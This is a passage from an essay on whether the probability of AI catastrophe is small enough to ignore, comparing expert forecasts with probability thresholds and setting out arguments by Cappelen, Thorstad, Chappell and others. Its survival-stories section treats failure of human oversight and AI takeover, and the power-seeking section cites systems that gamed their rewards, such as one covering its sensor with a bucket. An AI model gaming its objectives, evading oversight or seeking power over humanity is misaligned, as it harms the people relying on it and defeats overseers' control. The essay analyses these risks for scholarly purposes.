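No choice of group avoids every problem. If we include only people alive today, Kosonen notes, we may get the asteroid result again between ourselves and future generations. If we include everyone anywhere who faces a small probability, we might never get to ignore one, and what a person should do would depend on the choices of strangers, perhaps even on distant planets. Lowering the threshold until each missile counts would work only for that case. If someone replaced the billion missiles with a trillion weaker ones,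 the threshold would have to fall again, and no threshold above zero would be low enough for every case.

Any group's harmful effects have to count along with its helpful ones. Rethink Priorities warns against considering the chance that a project averts an AI catastrophe while ignoring the chance that it hastens one. If safety research also made dangerous systems arrive sooner, a larger group of donors would increase that danger too.

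### Whether grouping lets the mugger back in

Kosonen argues that the small chances of a billion missiles each stopping an asteroid can add up, even though a billion payments to Pascal's mugger don't. The missiles succeed or fail independently, while the payments all depend on whether the mugger has magical powers. If the probability that he does is 1 in a billion, it stays at 1 in a billion however many people pay him.

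A billion different muggers would be a harder case. If each had an independent 1 in a billion chance of being honest, there would be a 0.63 probability that at least one was, the same as for the missiles. Kosonen accepts that a person who considers the group shouldn't ignore muggers like these. But the muggers' chances are unlikely to be independent. As Kaczmarek points out, a promise like the mugger's can come true only in models that together receive a tiny share of a person's credence. If that share is 1 in a million, the probability that at least one mugger is honest can't exceed 1 in a million, however many there are.

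AI safety donations fall between the missile case and the mugger case. Two research projects can succeed or fail separately, but neither can prevent a takeover by broadly superhuman AI if such AI never exists. One person in the earlier examples has credence 0.2 in the growth model, where the chance of catastrophe is 0.05. The growth model therefore contributes 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 100, to that person's averaged probability of catastrophe, and all donors together can remove at most that much. For someone with credence 0.001 in the growth model and a chance of catastrophe of 0.01 under it, the limit is 1 in 100,000. If a huge joint effort removed 1% of that danger, it would lower this second person's averaged probability by 1 in 10 million, which is still below Lewis's cutoff.

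## How estimates of AI catastrophe compare with the thresholds

The examples so far used invented probabilities of catastrophe. Forecasters, AI researchers and philosophers have published estimates, and nearly all are well above the proposed thresholds. Anyone who dismisses AI catastrophe as too improbable therefore has to argue that these estimates are much too high.

### What forecasters and researchers estimate

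The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasting). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

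In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These scenarios resemble the plateau and growth models, but they describe AI in 2030, not the highest level it will ever reach. Even if progress is slow until 2030, AI could overtake people in the seventy years after that, so the 2% is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe under the plateau model. The 0.08% is closer to such an estimate, but it covers less than five years.

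The question also leaves out a permanent loss of human control in which few people die, so these figures may understate the probability of an AI catastrophe as defined here. A median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from experts' uncertainty about their own answers. In the 2026 round, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they differed over whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity.

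Estimates of lesser harms are much higher. The same experts gave a median probability of 62% that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round study from late 2025, in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nobody adopted new safeguards. That is over a hundred times the panel's 0.08%, but the study counted far more outcomes as catastrophic. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, these included a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Killing a tenth of humanity would mean roughly 800 times as many deaths, so comparing the study's 10% with a threshold would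 reveal little about the outcomes that matter here.

Older surveys asked more directly about extinction. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology). The median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. The highest quarter of superforecasters gave 1% or more, and the lowest quarter gave figures too close to zero to read from the essay's chart.

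A later project brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group predicted a 20% probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group predicted 0.12%.

The largest survey of researchers is also several years old. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. Their median probability for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction was about 5%. AlexChalk (2025) repeated this figure in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, a forum post looking for newer surveys with similar results. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it again in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described the results as "coming soon" in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025).

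Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) but did not ask them for a probability of catastrophe. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. A person can hold both views, since a risk that others exaggerate may still deserve attention. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages may not represent AI experts in general.

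### Four ways to survive

Some philosophers build an estimate out of parts instead of asking for a single number. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity might avoid destruction by AI. They describe four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
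- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any systems that do aim to destroy humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To find the probability of that, they multiply the probability that each one fails, given that the ones before it have failed. Take someone who gives a technical plateau a 10% chance of success, a cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The probability of destruction is

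0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216,

or about 22%. A person who gives each story a 50% chance gets 6.25%, and one who gives each a 10% chance gets about 66%. One who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%, which is exactly Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. The last two people differ by a factor of nine at each step, and over four steps this grows to a factor of 6,561.

Cappelen and colleagues think that 90% confidence at every step is unreasonable, because each story faces a serious problem. Heavy investment and recent progress count against a technical plateau. A ban would need the agreement of countries and companies that are racing each other. Powerful AI systems may come into conflict with people over resources and attempts to control them. Oversight depends on fallible people and devices, and it would have to work almost perfectly for as long as dangerous systems exist. Cappelen and colleagues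 conclude that the probability of destruction is at least about 5%. Even someone 80% confident that AI will plateau must be more than 75% confident in alignment or oversight to get below 5%, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

By the same multiplication, a person equally confident in all four stories would need about 95% confidence in each to get below Condorcet's threshold, 97% to get below one in a million, and 99.985% to get below Monton's.

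Their estimate covers a few thousand years, which makes it hard to compare with forecasts for 2100. The time span matters most for oversight, where small risks can build up. An annual risk of 1 in 10,000 would add up to about 26% over 3,000 years but only 0.7% by 2100. They also count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people free in their private lives.

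Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the multiplication but questions the numbers that people would put into it. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Once alignment has failed, those methods have failed too. If they make up half of all oversight methods, a person who would otherwise give oversight a 50% chance should give it only 25%, and the total rises from 6.25% to

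0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%.

Counting a ban on AI research as another method of oversight that has failed by this stage raises the total to about 10.4%. These figures depend on dividing confidence equally among possibilities that nobody can tell apart, a principle Grossi admits is controversial. The original model's probabilities are already conditional on the earlier failures, so the figures don't contradict it. They are better read as a warning that people may forget this condition when they choose a number.

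Grossi also objects that there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of, which would lower the estimate. Adding one catch-all survival story with a 50% chance of success halves the total to 3.125%. If the catch-all covers four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the total falls to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many such stories there are, so Grossi concludes that the model supports neither a particular number nor a range. The stories can also interfere with each other. For example, a failed attempt to ban AI research might leave people with outdated methods of oversight when powerful AI arrives anyway.

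This is a strong objection to any precise figure, but the probability of catastrophe would fall below the thresholds only if there were many unknown stories. If each story has a 50% chance of success, it would take 14 to get below Buffon's threshold, ten more than the model lists. It would take 20 to get below one in a million and about 51 to get below Monton's threshold. There could also be unknown ways for AI to destroy humanity, which would raise the probability.

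*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that researchers across the field disagree about both the structure of catastrophe scenarios and the values of their main parameters, which makes it hard to use their analyses directly to set risk thresholds or choose between policies.

### The gap in orders of magnitude

The table shows how many orders of magnitude each estimate is above each threshold, so 2 means the estimate is a hundred times higher. The one-in-a-million column is Lewis's cutoff.

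| Estimate | Probability | Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 1 in a million | Monton, about 1 in 2 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel 2026, slow progress, by 2030 | 0.08% | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 12.2 |
| Expert panel 2026, slow progress, by 2100 | 2% | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 13.6 |
| Expert panel 2026, rapid progress, by 2030 | 1% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 13.3 |
| Expert panel 2026, rapid progress, by 2100 | 10% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 14.3 |
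| Cappelen and colleagues, 2025, lower limit | 5% | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 14.0 |
| Cappelen and colleagues, 2025, 90% confidence in each story | 0.01% | 0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 11.3 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 14.0 |
| Tournament 2022, AI experts, by 2100 | 3% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 13.8 |
| Tournament 2022, superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 12.9 |
| Sceptical group in the collaboration, by 2100 | 0.12% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 12.4 |

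No estimate in the table is below any threshold. Even the sceptical group's figure is about 12 times Buffon's threshold, and the expert panel's figure for 2100 under slow progress is 200 times that threshold. Monton's threshold is so low that it has no bearing on the debate about AI.

The table shows typical answers, but some informed people give much lower ones. In the 2022 tournament, some superforecasters in the lowest quarter may have given estimates below Buffon's threshold. Field notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the probability of existential catastrophe effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. A threshold rule could permit LeCun to ignore the risk, but not someone who accepts the median forecast and finds the subject far-fetched.

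Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on the length of time considered. Buffon took his figure from the risk of dying within a day. Spread evenly over the days until the end of 2100, the panel's 10% comes to about 1 in 260,000 per day, which is below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. But as the earlier examples showed, splitting a risk by date can bring almost any risk below a threshold. Decisions about AI have effects that last far longer than a day, so a risk small enough to ignore for one day may still be a good reason to act.

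### Evidence for growth and for a plateau

The panel's estimates depend heavily on how capable AI becomes, so evidence about capability should affect a person's averaged probability of catastrophe. Some of the strongest evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks the system completes at a set success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

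Forecasters have underestimated how quickly these horizons grow. When the expert panel's previous round opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that AI completed 80% of the time took people an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the round closed. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from a group that models when AI will be able to replace human programmers, moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

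These results make an early plateau less likely, and a person who gives the growth model a credence of 0.001 would have to explain them. They don't establish the growth model, because the trend could stop and because the model requires AI to exceed human ability across a broad range of tasks, not only in software. Even very long time horizons wouldn't show what powerful AI systems would try to do or whether people could stop them.

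Experts also disagree about how to interpret such measurements. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI sped up AI research. Some people expect AI that automates its own development to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic.

The best survey evidence for slower change comes from the same expert panel. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that the great majority of its forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. By spring 2026, experts on average gave a 35% probability that AI would matter about as much as electricity by 2040, a higher probability than they gave any other answer. They gave 24% to an impact closer to that of agriculture and 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans.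 A technology as important as electricity could transform the economy without threatening human control.

But this panel's forecasts are now only weak support for confidence in a plateau. Experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their forecasts of AI's impact. And by 8 May, AI had already nearly reached the time horizon that the median expert expected for the end of 2026.

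Cappelen and colleagues discuss several arguments for a plateau that don't rely on forecasts. Intelligence may be a collection of different abilities with no single scale, so that improving some of them never adds up to general superiority. Larger language models may not learn to plan without a fundamentally new design, and developers may run out of human writing to train them on. In Field's survey, only 27% of experts agreed that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

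If existing methods run out, researchers may find others. Cappelen and colleagues think the doubts about data and planning apply more to the next few decades than to the next few thousand years. They also argue that AI need not be superintelligent to be dangerous, because millions of systems with roughly human ability might control much of the economy and many weapons. On that view, a plateau near the human level would offer less protection than the plateau model implies.

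More capability tests may not settle disagreements about existential risk from AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a set of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk rarely disagreed about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, agreed on what AI could do at the time and on how bad extinction would be, but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. A longer time horizon is evidence about the speed of improvement, but much weaker evidence about recovery.

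### Whether powerful AI would seek power

A person could accept the growth model and still give it a low chance of catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises one of the main arguments for a high chance. The argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for achieving almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek it. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

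- Having power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the first. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system could likewise find power useful and still care too much about other things to take it from humanity.

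Defenders often reply that developers will build misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what people want. Thorstad grants that some misalignment is likely, but argues that it need not be dangerous: a system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The well-known examples of misalignment involve simple systems. One, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see them. Another learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests. Thorstad expects language models to misread their goals less badly, because they understand human morality. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone cancer to speed up the search for a cure, and it refused on moral grounds.

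The refusal is weak evidence about catastrophe, because what a system says in a conversation may differ from what it does when it works on its own for days. The distinction between the three claims matters more. Someone who was confident of catastrophe because power is useful to almost any agent should be less confident after reading Thorstad.

Thorstad argues that the leading arguments don't establish the last claim, but a claim that hasn't been established can still have a probability of 5% or 30%. In Carlsmith's six-step model, which Bates used, the criticism applies mainly to two steps: that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones, and that some misaligned systems will seek power on a large scale. If a reader persuaded by Thorstad divided the probability of each of these steps by ten, an overall estimate of 10% would fall to 0.1%, which is still ten times Buffon's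 threshold. The criticism also doesn't apply to people deliberately using AI to cause mass death.

### How wrong the estimates would have to be

Narayanan and Kapoor reject these estimates altogether. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for extinction caused by AI. The first is to use past cases, but nothing similar has happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, using the frequency of small impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment, which the sceptic has little reason to trust.

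A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of tiny probabilities are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. The second greatly exaggerates rare dangers, but the two look almost identical on everyday questions. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. Records also don't show which of the groups that have made forecasts about AI is more accurate. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared answers to 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally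 well overall.

They suspect the published numbers are too high. People who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring methods also set an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, which makes it safer to guess high.

These are good reasons to distrust the difference between 2% and 5%, but weaker reasons to think that the risk is below a threshold. An estimate of 2% would have to be more than 200 times too high for the true figure to be below Buffon's threshold, more than 20,000 times too high for it to be below one in a million, and about 40 trillion times too high for it to be below Monton's threshold.

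The mere possibility that the estimate is that wrong also isn't enough, because averaging over the possibilities gives a floor, as it did with rival models. Suppose a person thinks that either the 2% is right or the risk is zero. The averaged probability is below Buffon's threshold only if they are more than 99.5% confident that the panel is wrong. For a threshold of one in a million, they must be more than 99.995% confident.

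Uncertainty can raise the mean probability above the middle estimate. If the true figure is equally likely to be 0.2%, 2% or 20%, the mean is 7.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the errors are mostly overestimates. But if the true figure is equally likely to be 2%, 0.02% or 0.0002%, the mean is still about 0.67%, or 67 times Buffon's threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody should be assigning these credences either. That would be consistent, but it would also rule out arguing that AI catastrophe is below a threshold, because a threshold rule needs a probability to test. They think governments should not restrict people's freedom based on probability estimates that nobody can justify, and should prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that the risk could also be high, so policies should help in that case too. When a US official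 called her estimate of 15% optimistic, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that it was about a thousand times too high to be called that. This suggests they would consider a probability of about 0.015% low, which is still slightly above Buffon's threshold.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities when a decision can't be postponed. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on, but the managers still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about AI is also a choice that relies on some view of the risk. This answers the objection that the probabilities are imprecise, but it doesn't show that they are high enough to justify any particular restriction. That also depends on the restriction's drawbacks and how much it would reduce the danger.

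An alternative is to use two numbers, so that an estimate shows both what the evidence supports and how much is unknown. An issue brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and might guess that the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. The brief's first measure, Belief, is the degree to which the evidence supports a star. It is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The second, Plausibility, is the degree to which the evidence leaves a star possible. It is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. The gap between the two measures comes from ignorance about the unseen sides.

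Someone who thinks there is almost no direct evidence for an AI catastrophe, and little that rules one out, would give it a Belief near zero and a high Plausibility. Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, they could ignore the catastrophe if they used its Belief, but not if they used its Plausibility.

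## Whether a risk can be negligible while one gives it real credence

Someone can accept a published estimate of AI catastrophe, agree that it is above every plausible threshold, and still call the risk negligible. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, writes that when other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, he usually can't tell what they mean. They might think the risk is tiny, or they might think people should ignore it even though it isn't. A person who calls the risk negligible could be making any of three claims:

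- Their credence in a catastrophe is close to zero.
- Their credence is well above zero, but they may treat it as zero in this decision.
- Their credence is well above zero and counts in full, but acting on it would cost too much.

A threshold rule lets a person treat a risk as having zero probability even though they give it real credence. Disregarding a risk because its expected loss is small doesn't require such a rule. For example, someone who puts the probability of losing all eight billion people now alive at one in a trillion faces an expected loss of only 0.008 deaths. Someone who objects to the cost of a precaution isn't applying a threshold rule either, because they have already given the risk its full weight.

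A change in a safeguard's price helps to show whether a person rejects it because it costs too much or because they treat the risk as zero. If it becomes a thousand times cheaper, someone who objected to the cost may well buy it, but someone who treats the risk as zero still won't unless it is free.

### When a precaution costs more than it saves

Suppose a person has credence 0.1 in the growth model, where the chance of catastrophe is 0.01, and thinks a catastrophe is impossible under the plateau model. Their averaged probability of catastrophe is 0.001. They are considering two proposals, a research programme and a halt, and they count only people now alive. The research programme's effect is the one Greaves and MacAskill suggested for $1 billion, and the figures for the halt are invented.

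| | Research programme | Ten-year halt to AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk removed | 1% | 50% |
| Lives saved on average | 0.001 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 80,000 | 0.001 × 0.5 × 8 billion = 4 million |
| Cost | $1 billion | 20 million deaths from delayed medicines |
| Result | $12,500 per life saved | Five lives lost for each one saved |

This person funds the research and opposes the halt without ignoring any outcome. If they came to put the chance of catastrophe under growth at 0.1, the halt would save 40 million lives on average and they would support it. Counting people not yet born could also change their answer. Under a threshold rule, though, once a person has dropped an outcome, it no longer matters how many people it would kill.

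A commenter on Chappell's post argues that even if superhuman AI had a 1% probability of arriving within ten years, people should put their efforts elsewhere, because nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet, and companies, universities and governments already take the risk seriously. This objection concerns how much of the risk more research would remove. If it would remove none, the research would save nobody, however probable the catastrophe. That is a reasonable objection to funding the research, but it gives no reason to ignore the risk when better precautions become available.

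### Setting a probability aside without denying it

The best case for treating a real credence as zero begins with gambles whose probabilities nobody disputes. Nicholas Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), discusses the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg game in which wins alternate with losses. If the first heads comes on flip n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The expected value is

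1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

The total depends on the order of the terms, and a suitable order can produce any number. Expected value theory therefore can't assign the game a value. Nicholas Smith questions whether the values and probabilities of a gamble's outcomes must determine what it is worth to a rational person. On his view, a person may ignore very improbable outcomes when making a decision. Someone who counts only the first 20 flips values the game at about 67 cents, and can still agree that the chance of 20 tails in a row is exactly 1 in 1,048,576.

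Martin Smith also separates ignoring a risk from denying its probability. In his theory, the evidence fixes the probability of every outcome, and ignoring an outcome changes only the weights in one calculation. He allows two ways of deciding, one that counts every outcome and one that leaves out sufficiently abnormal ones. In his reply to critics, Smith suggests treating these as separate standards for judging an action, neither of which outranks the other. He also thinks that ignoring a risk can be rational even when it saves no time or effort, as when a shopper ignores the possibility of hitting an envoy's car and starting a nuclear war.

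Smith stresses that a possibility can be ignored only in a particular decision and on particular evidence. The shopper may ignore nuclear war when choosing a shop, but that doesn't entitle them to ignore it when voting on an arms treaty. Similarly, a person might ignore an AI catastrophe when asking a chatbot for a recipe and still have to consider it when writing safety rules for AI companies.

### A person with 10% credence in growth

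The person in the cost comparison can't use Buffon's threshold to ignore a takeover or call the growth model outlandish in Kaczmarek's sense. The best remaining way to ignore a takeover is to argue that it would be abnormal, since Martin Smith's theory can permit people to ignore even a fairly probable outcome, such as the collapse of a roof on 20 supports.

Whether it helps depends on where the 10% comes from. If it is the sum of many separate surprises, as in the earlier example of 20 lines of research, growth would need as much special explanation as a single breakthrough, and the person may be able to ignore it. If they instead looked at the trend in AI capability and concluded that it has a 10% probability of continuing far enough, growth is what happens when nothing interferes, and it is hard to see why it would need special explanation. If they have little idea what AI will do and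 picked 10% as a cautious guess, growth and a plateau may be equally normal, and the person can ignore neither.

The person could still argue that a takeover would be abnormal even if growth happened. That may be right, but the argument then doesn't depend on their low credence in growth, since someone certain of growth could make it too.

The permission also causes trouble when a person uses it only on some days. Suppose that growth is abnormal enough to ignore. On Monday the person counts it anyway and pays $1 for a ticket worth $20 if growth happens, which at 10% credence is worth $2 on average. On Tuesday they ignore growth and accept $1 in exchange for a promise to pay $50 if it happens, which looks like a sure gain. Across the two deals, they break even if AI levels off and lose $30 if it doesn't.

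Under Martin Smith's theory, which breaks ties by expected value, the person must refuse these deals as a package, because refusing both is never worse and might be better, but may accept each deal separately. They can avoid the trap by always ignoring growth, but then they would have to turn down a $1 ticket that pays $1,000 if growth happens. Few people who sincerely gave growth a 10% probability would do that, and anyone who would buy the ticket needs to explain why growth counts when they could win money but not when other people might die.

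### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad, who criticised the arguments for power-seeking AI, also objects to how some people arrive at numbers like the 10% assumed so far. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he criticises longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority. Many arguments for longtermism rely on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that the risk of extinction is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries.

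Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is implausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it. Without disputing either point, a defender can reply that the hypothesis surely deserves some sizeable probability, such as 1%, and that 1% of an enormous value is still enormous. Thorstad calls this reply the nontrivial probability gambit and gives three reasons to reject it.

People can invent high-stakes possibilities without end. An old objection to Pascal's wager is that there might be a god who punishes believers. Thorstad adds a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. We should answer such suggestions by arguing that they are implausible, and he asks for the same kind of argument about the time of perils.

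His next reason is that most detailed claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because they exclude one another and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The strong version of the time of perils hypothesis is that the risk of extinction is perhaps 10–20% this century, will drop by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million years or more. He doubts that this combination of claims deserves a probability anything like 1%, and thinks it isn't obvious that it deserves even 10⁻¹⁵.

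Finally, each use of the gambit lowers the argument's overall probability. If an argument needs several doubtful claims to be true together, and each gets 1% given the others, every claim divides the probability by 100. Eight such claims bring it to 10⁻¹⁶, which is below even Monton's threshold. A defender who uses the gambit for the size of the future population, the time of perils and the correct decision theory can end up with a probability that is negligible under almost any threshold rule.

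An exchange about *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, shows what bothers him. The essay suggests a 5% or 10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgment. The essay gives reasons to think the probability isn't tiny. For example, humanity may face the danger from the arrival of superhuman AI only once, while nuclear war remains a threat every year. But these reasons don't support 5% over 0.5%.

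These objections are strongest against arguments that depend on trillions of future people. Thorstad also says the claim of a high near-term risk from AI needs more support. But the case for the research programme in the table counted only people now alive, so it didn't rely on the time of perils hypothesis. Dropping the assumption of a million years of safety lowers the estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be, but not of how probable it is.

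### Chappell's reply

Chappell argued that if one credible model implies extremely high stakes, a 1% credence in it is enough to make the expected stakes high. To rule out high expected stakes, a person has to show that the model is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so". On this view, a near-zero credence is also a strong claim and needs as much support as a sizeable one.

In comments on Thorstad's post, he replies that he was explaining how expected value works, with illustrative numbers for readers who roughly share his starting point, and wasn't trying to persuade anyone who thinks the probability is negligible. He objects that Thorstad had earlier drawn conclusions from the claim that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false", although a probably false hypothesis can still deserve a lot of weight. He also thinks the carols scenario is far less credible than the time of perils,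 and agrees that anyone who disputes this needs to discuss it directly.

Figures from *Extinction risk and longtermism* show how much an unlikely model can matter. A well-known review of the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, which gives humanity about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the annual risk is at least ten times lower. At 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving that long is about 37%. Someone who is 99% confident in the higher risk and gives the lower one only 1% should put the probability of survival at about

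0.99 × 0.000045 + 0.01 × 0.37 = 0.0037,

or 1 in 270. Their favourite model alone would have made them about 80 times too pessimistic.

Chappell's argument for taking AI safety seriously is deliberately minimal. In outline:

1. Humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, since nothing makes it impossible in principle. A reasonable person should allow at least a 1% probability that this happens within five years.
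2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long.
3. Even if progress is slower, people could gradually lose power to AI.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1% probability of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is such a risk.

He concludes that AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions, but leaves open which ones. The argument doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. Someone who accepts the 1% and thinks superintelligence would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe gets a probability of 1 in 10,000, exactly Buffon's threshold. Someone who uses a somewhat higher threshold could accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, but they would then be relying on a decision rule that they would have to defend.

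The sceptical commenter rejects the first step instead. They argue that any given decade has far less than a 1% probability of producing superintelligence, and that language models lack abilities a superintelligence would need, such as noticing which skills it lacks and learning them. They point out that people were already excited about machine intelligence in the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerating what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do. The first general-purpose digital computer came a century later. Chappell replies that a decade with surprising progress and worried experts isn't typical. Lovelace's contemporaries could reasonably have been 99% sure that they would soon hit an obstacle and still have given rapid progress a 1% chance.

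Another commenter shows how a person might build a starting probability. If superhuman AI has a 25% probability of arriving within a century, spreading that evenly gives 2.5% per decade. Cutting the figure for the coming decade to a fifth, to be cautious, leaves 0.5%. The 25% is a judgment, but a critic can see which number to dispute.

### What Thorstad and Chappell disagree about

Their dispute is mostly about starting probabilities and who has to justify them. Suppose that about 10¹⁰ lives are at stake in a catastrophe if the time of perils hypothesis is false, and 10¹⁶ if it is true. For someone with a credence of 1% in the hypothesis, the expected number of extra lives at stake is 10¹⁴, ten thousand times the number in the present generation. For someone with a credence of 10⁻¹⁵, it is 10. Both people can maximize expected value and still disagree about nearly everything that depends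 on the distant future.

Decision rules matter less here. Thorstad mentions thresholds mainly to show that repeated use of the gambit can push a probability below them, and his main complaint doesn't depend on any threshold. One reader of his post similarly thought that Thorstad obviously understands expected value, so the real question is whether the time of perils deserves very low credence. The reader would probably side with Chappell if "very low" meant below 1 in 10,000.

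They also disagree about evidence, mainly about how much a claim needs before it deserves a credence of 1%. Thorstad treats a tiny probability as the default for a strong claim. That is reasonable for a claim with many precise parts, such as a million years of safety, but less so for "AI will come to exceed human ability broadly", which could come true in many ways and whose denial is also a strong claim about all future technology. Evidence about growth, such as METR's measurements, also arrives every few months, whereas nobody can observe whether the world will be safe in the year 100,000. Thorstad's demand for argument is fair in both cases, but people can do much more to meet it for the growth model.

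### Doing without a threshold

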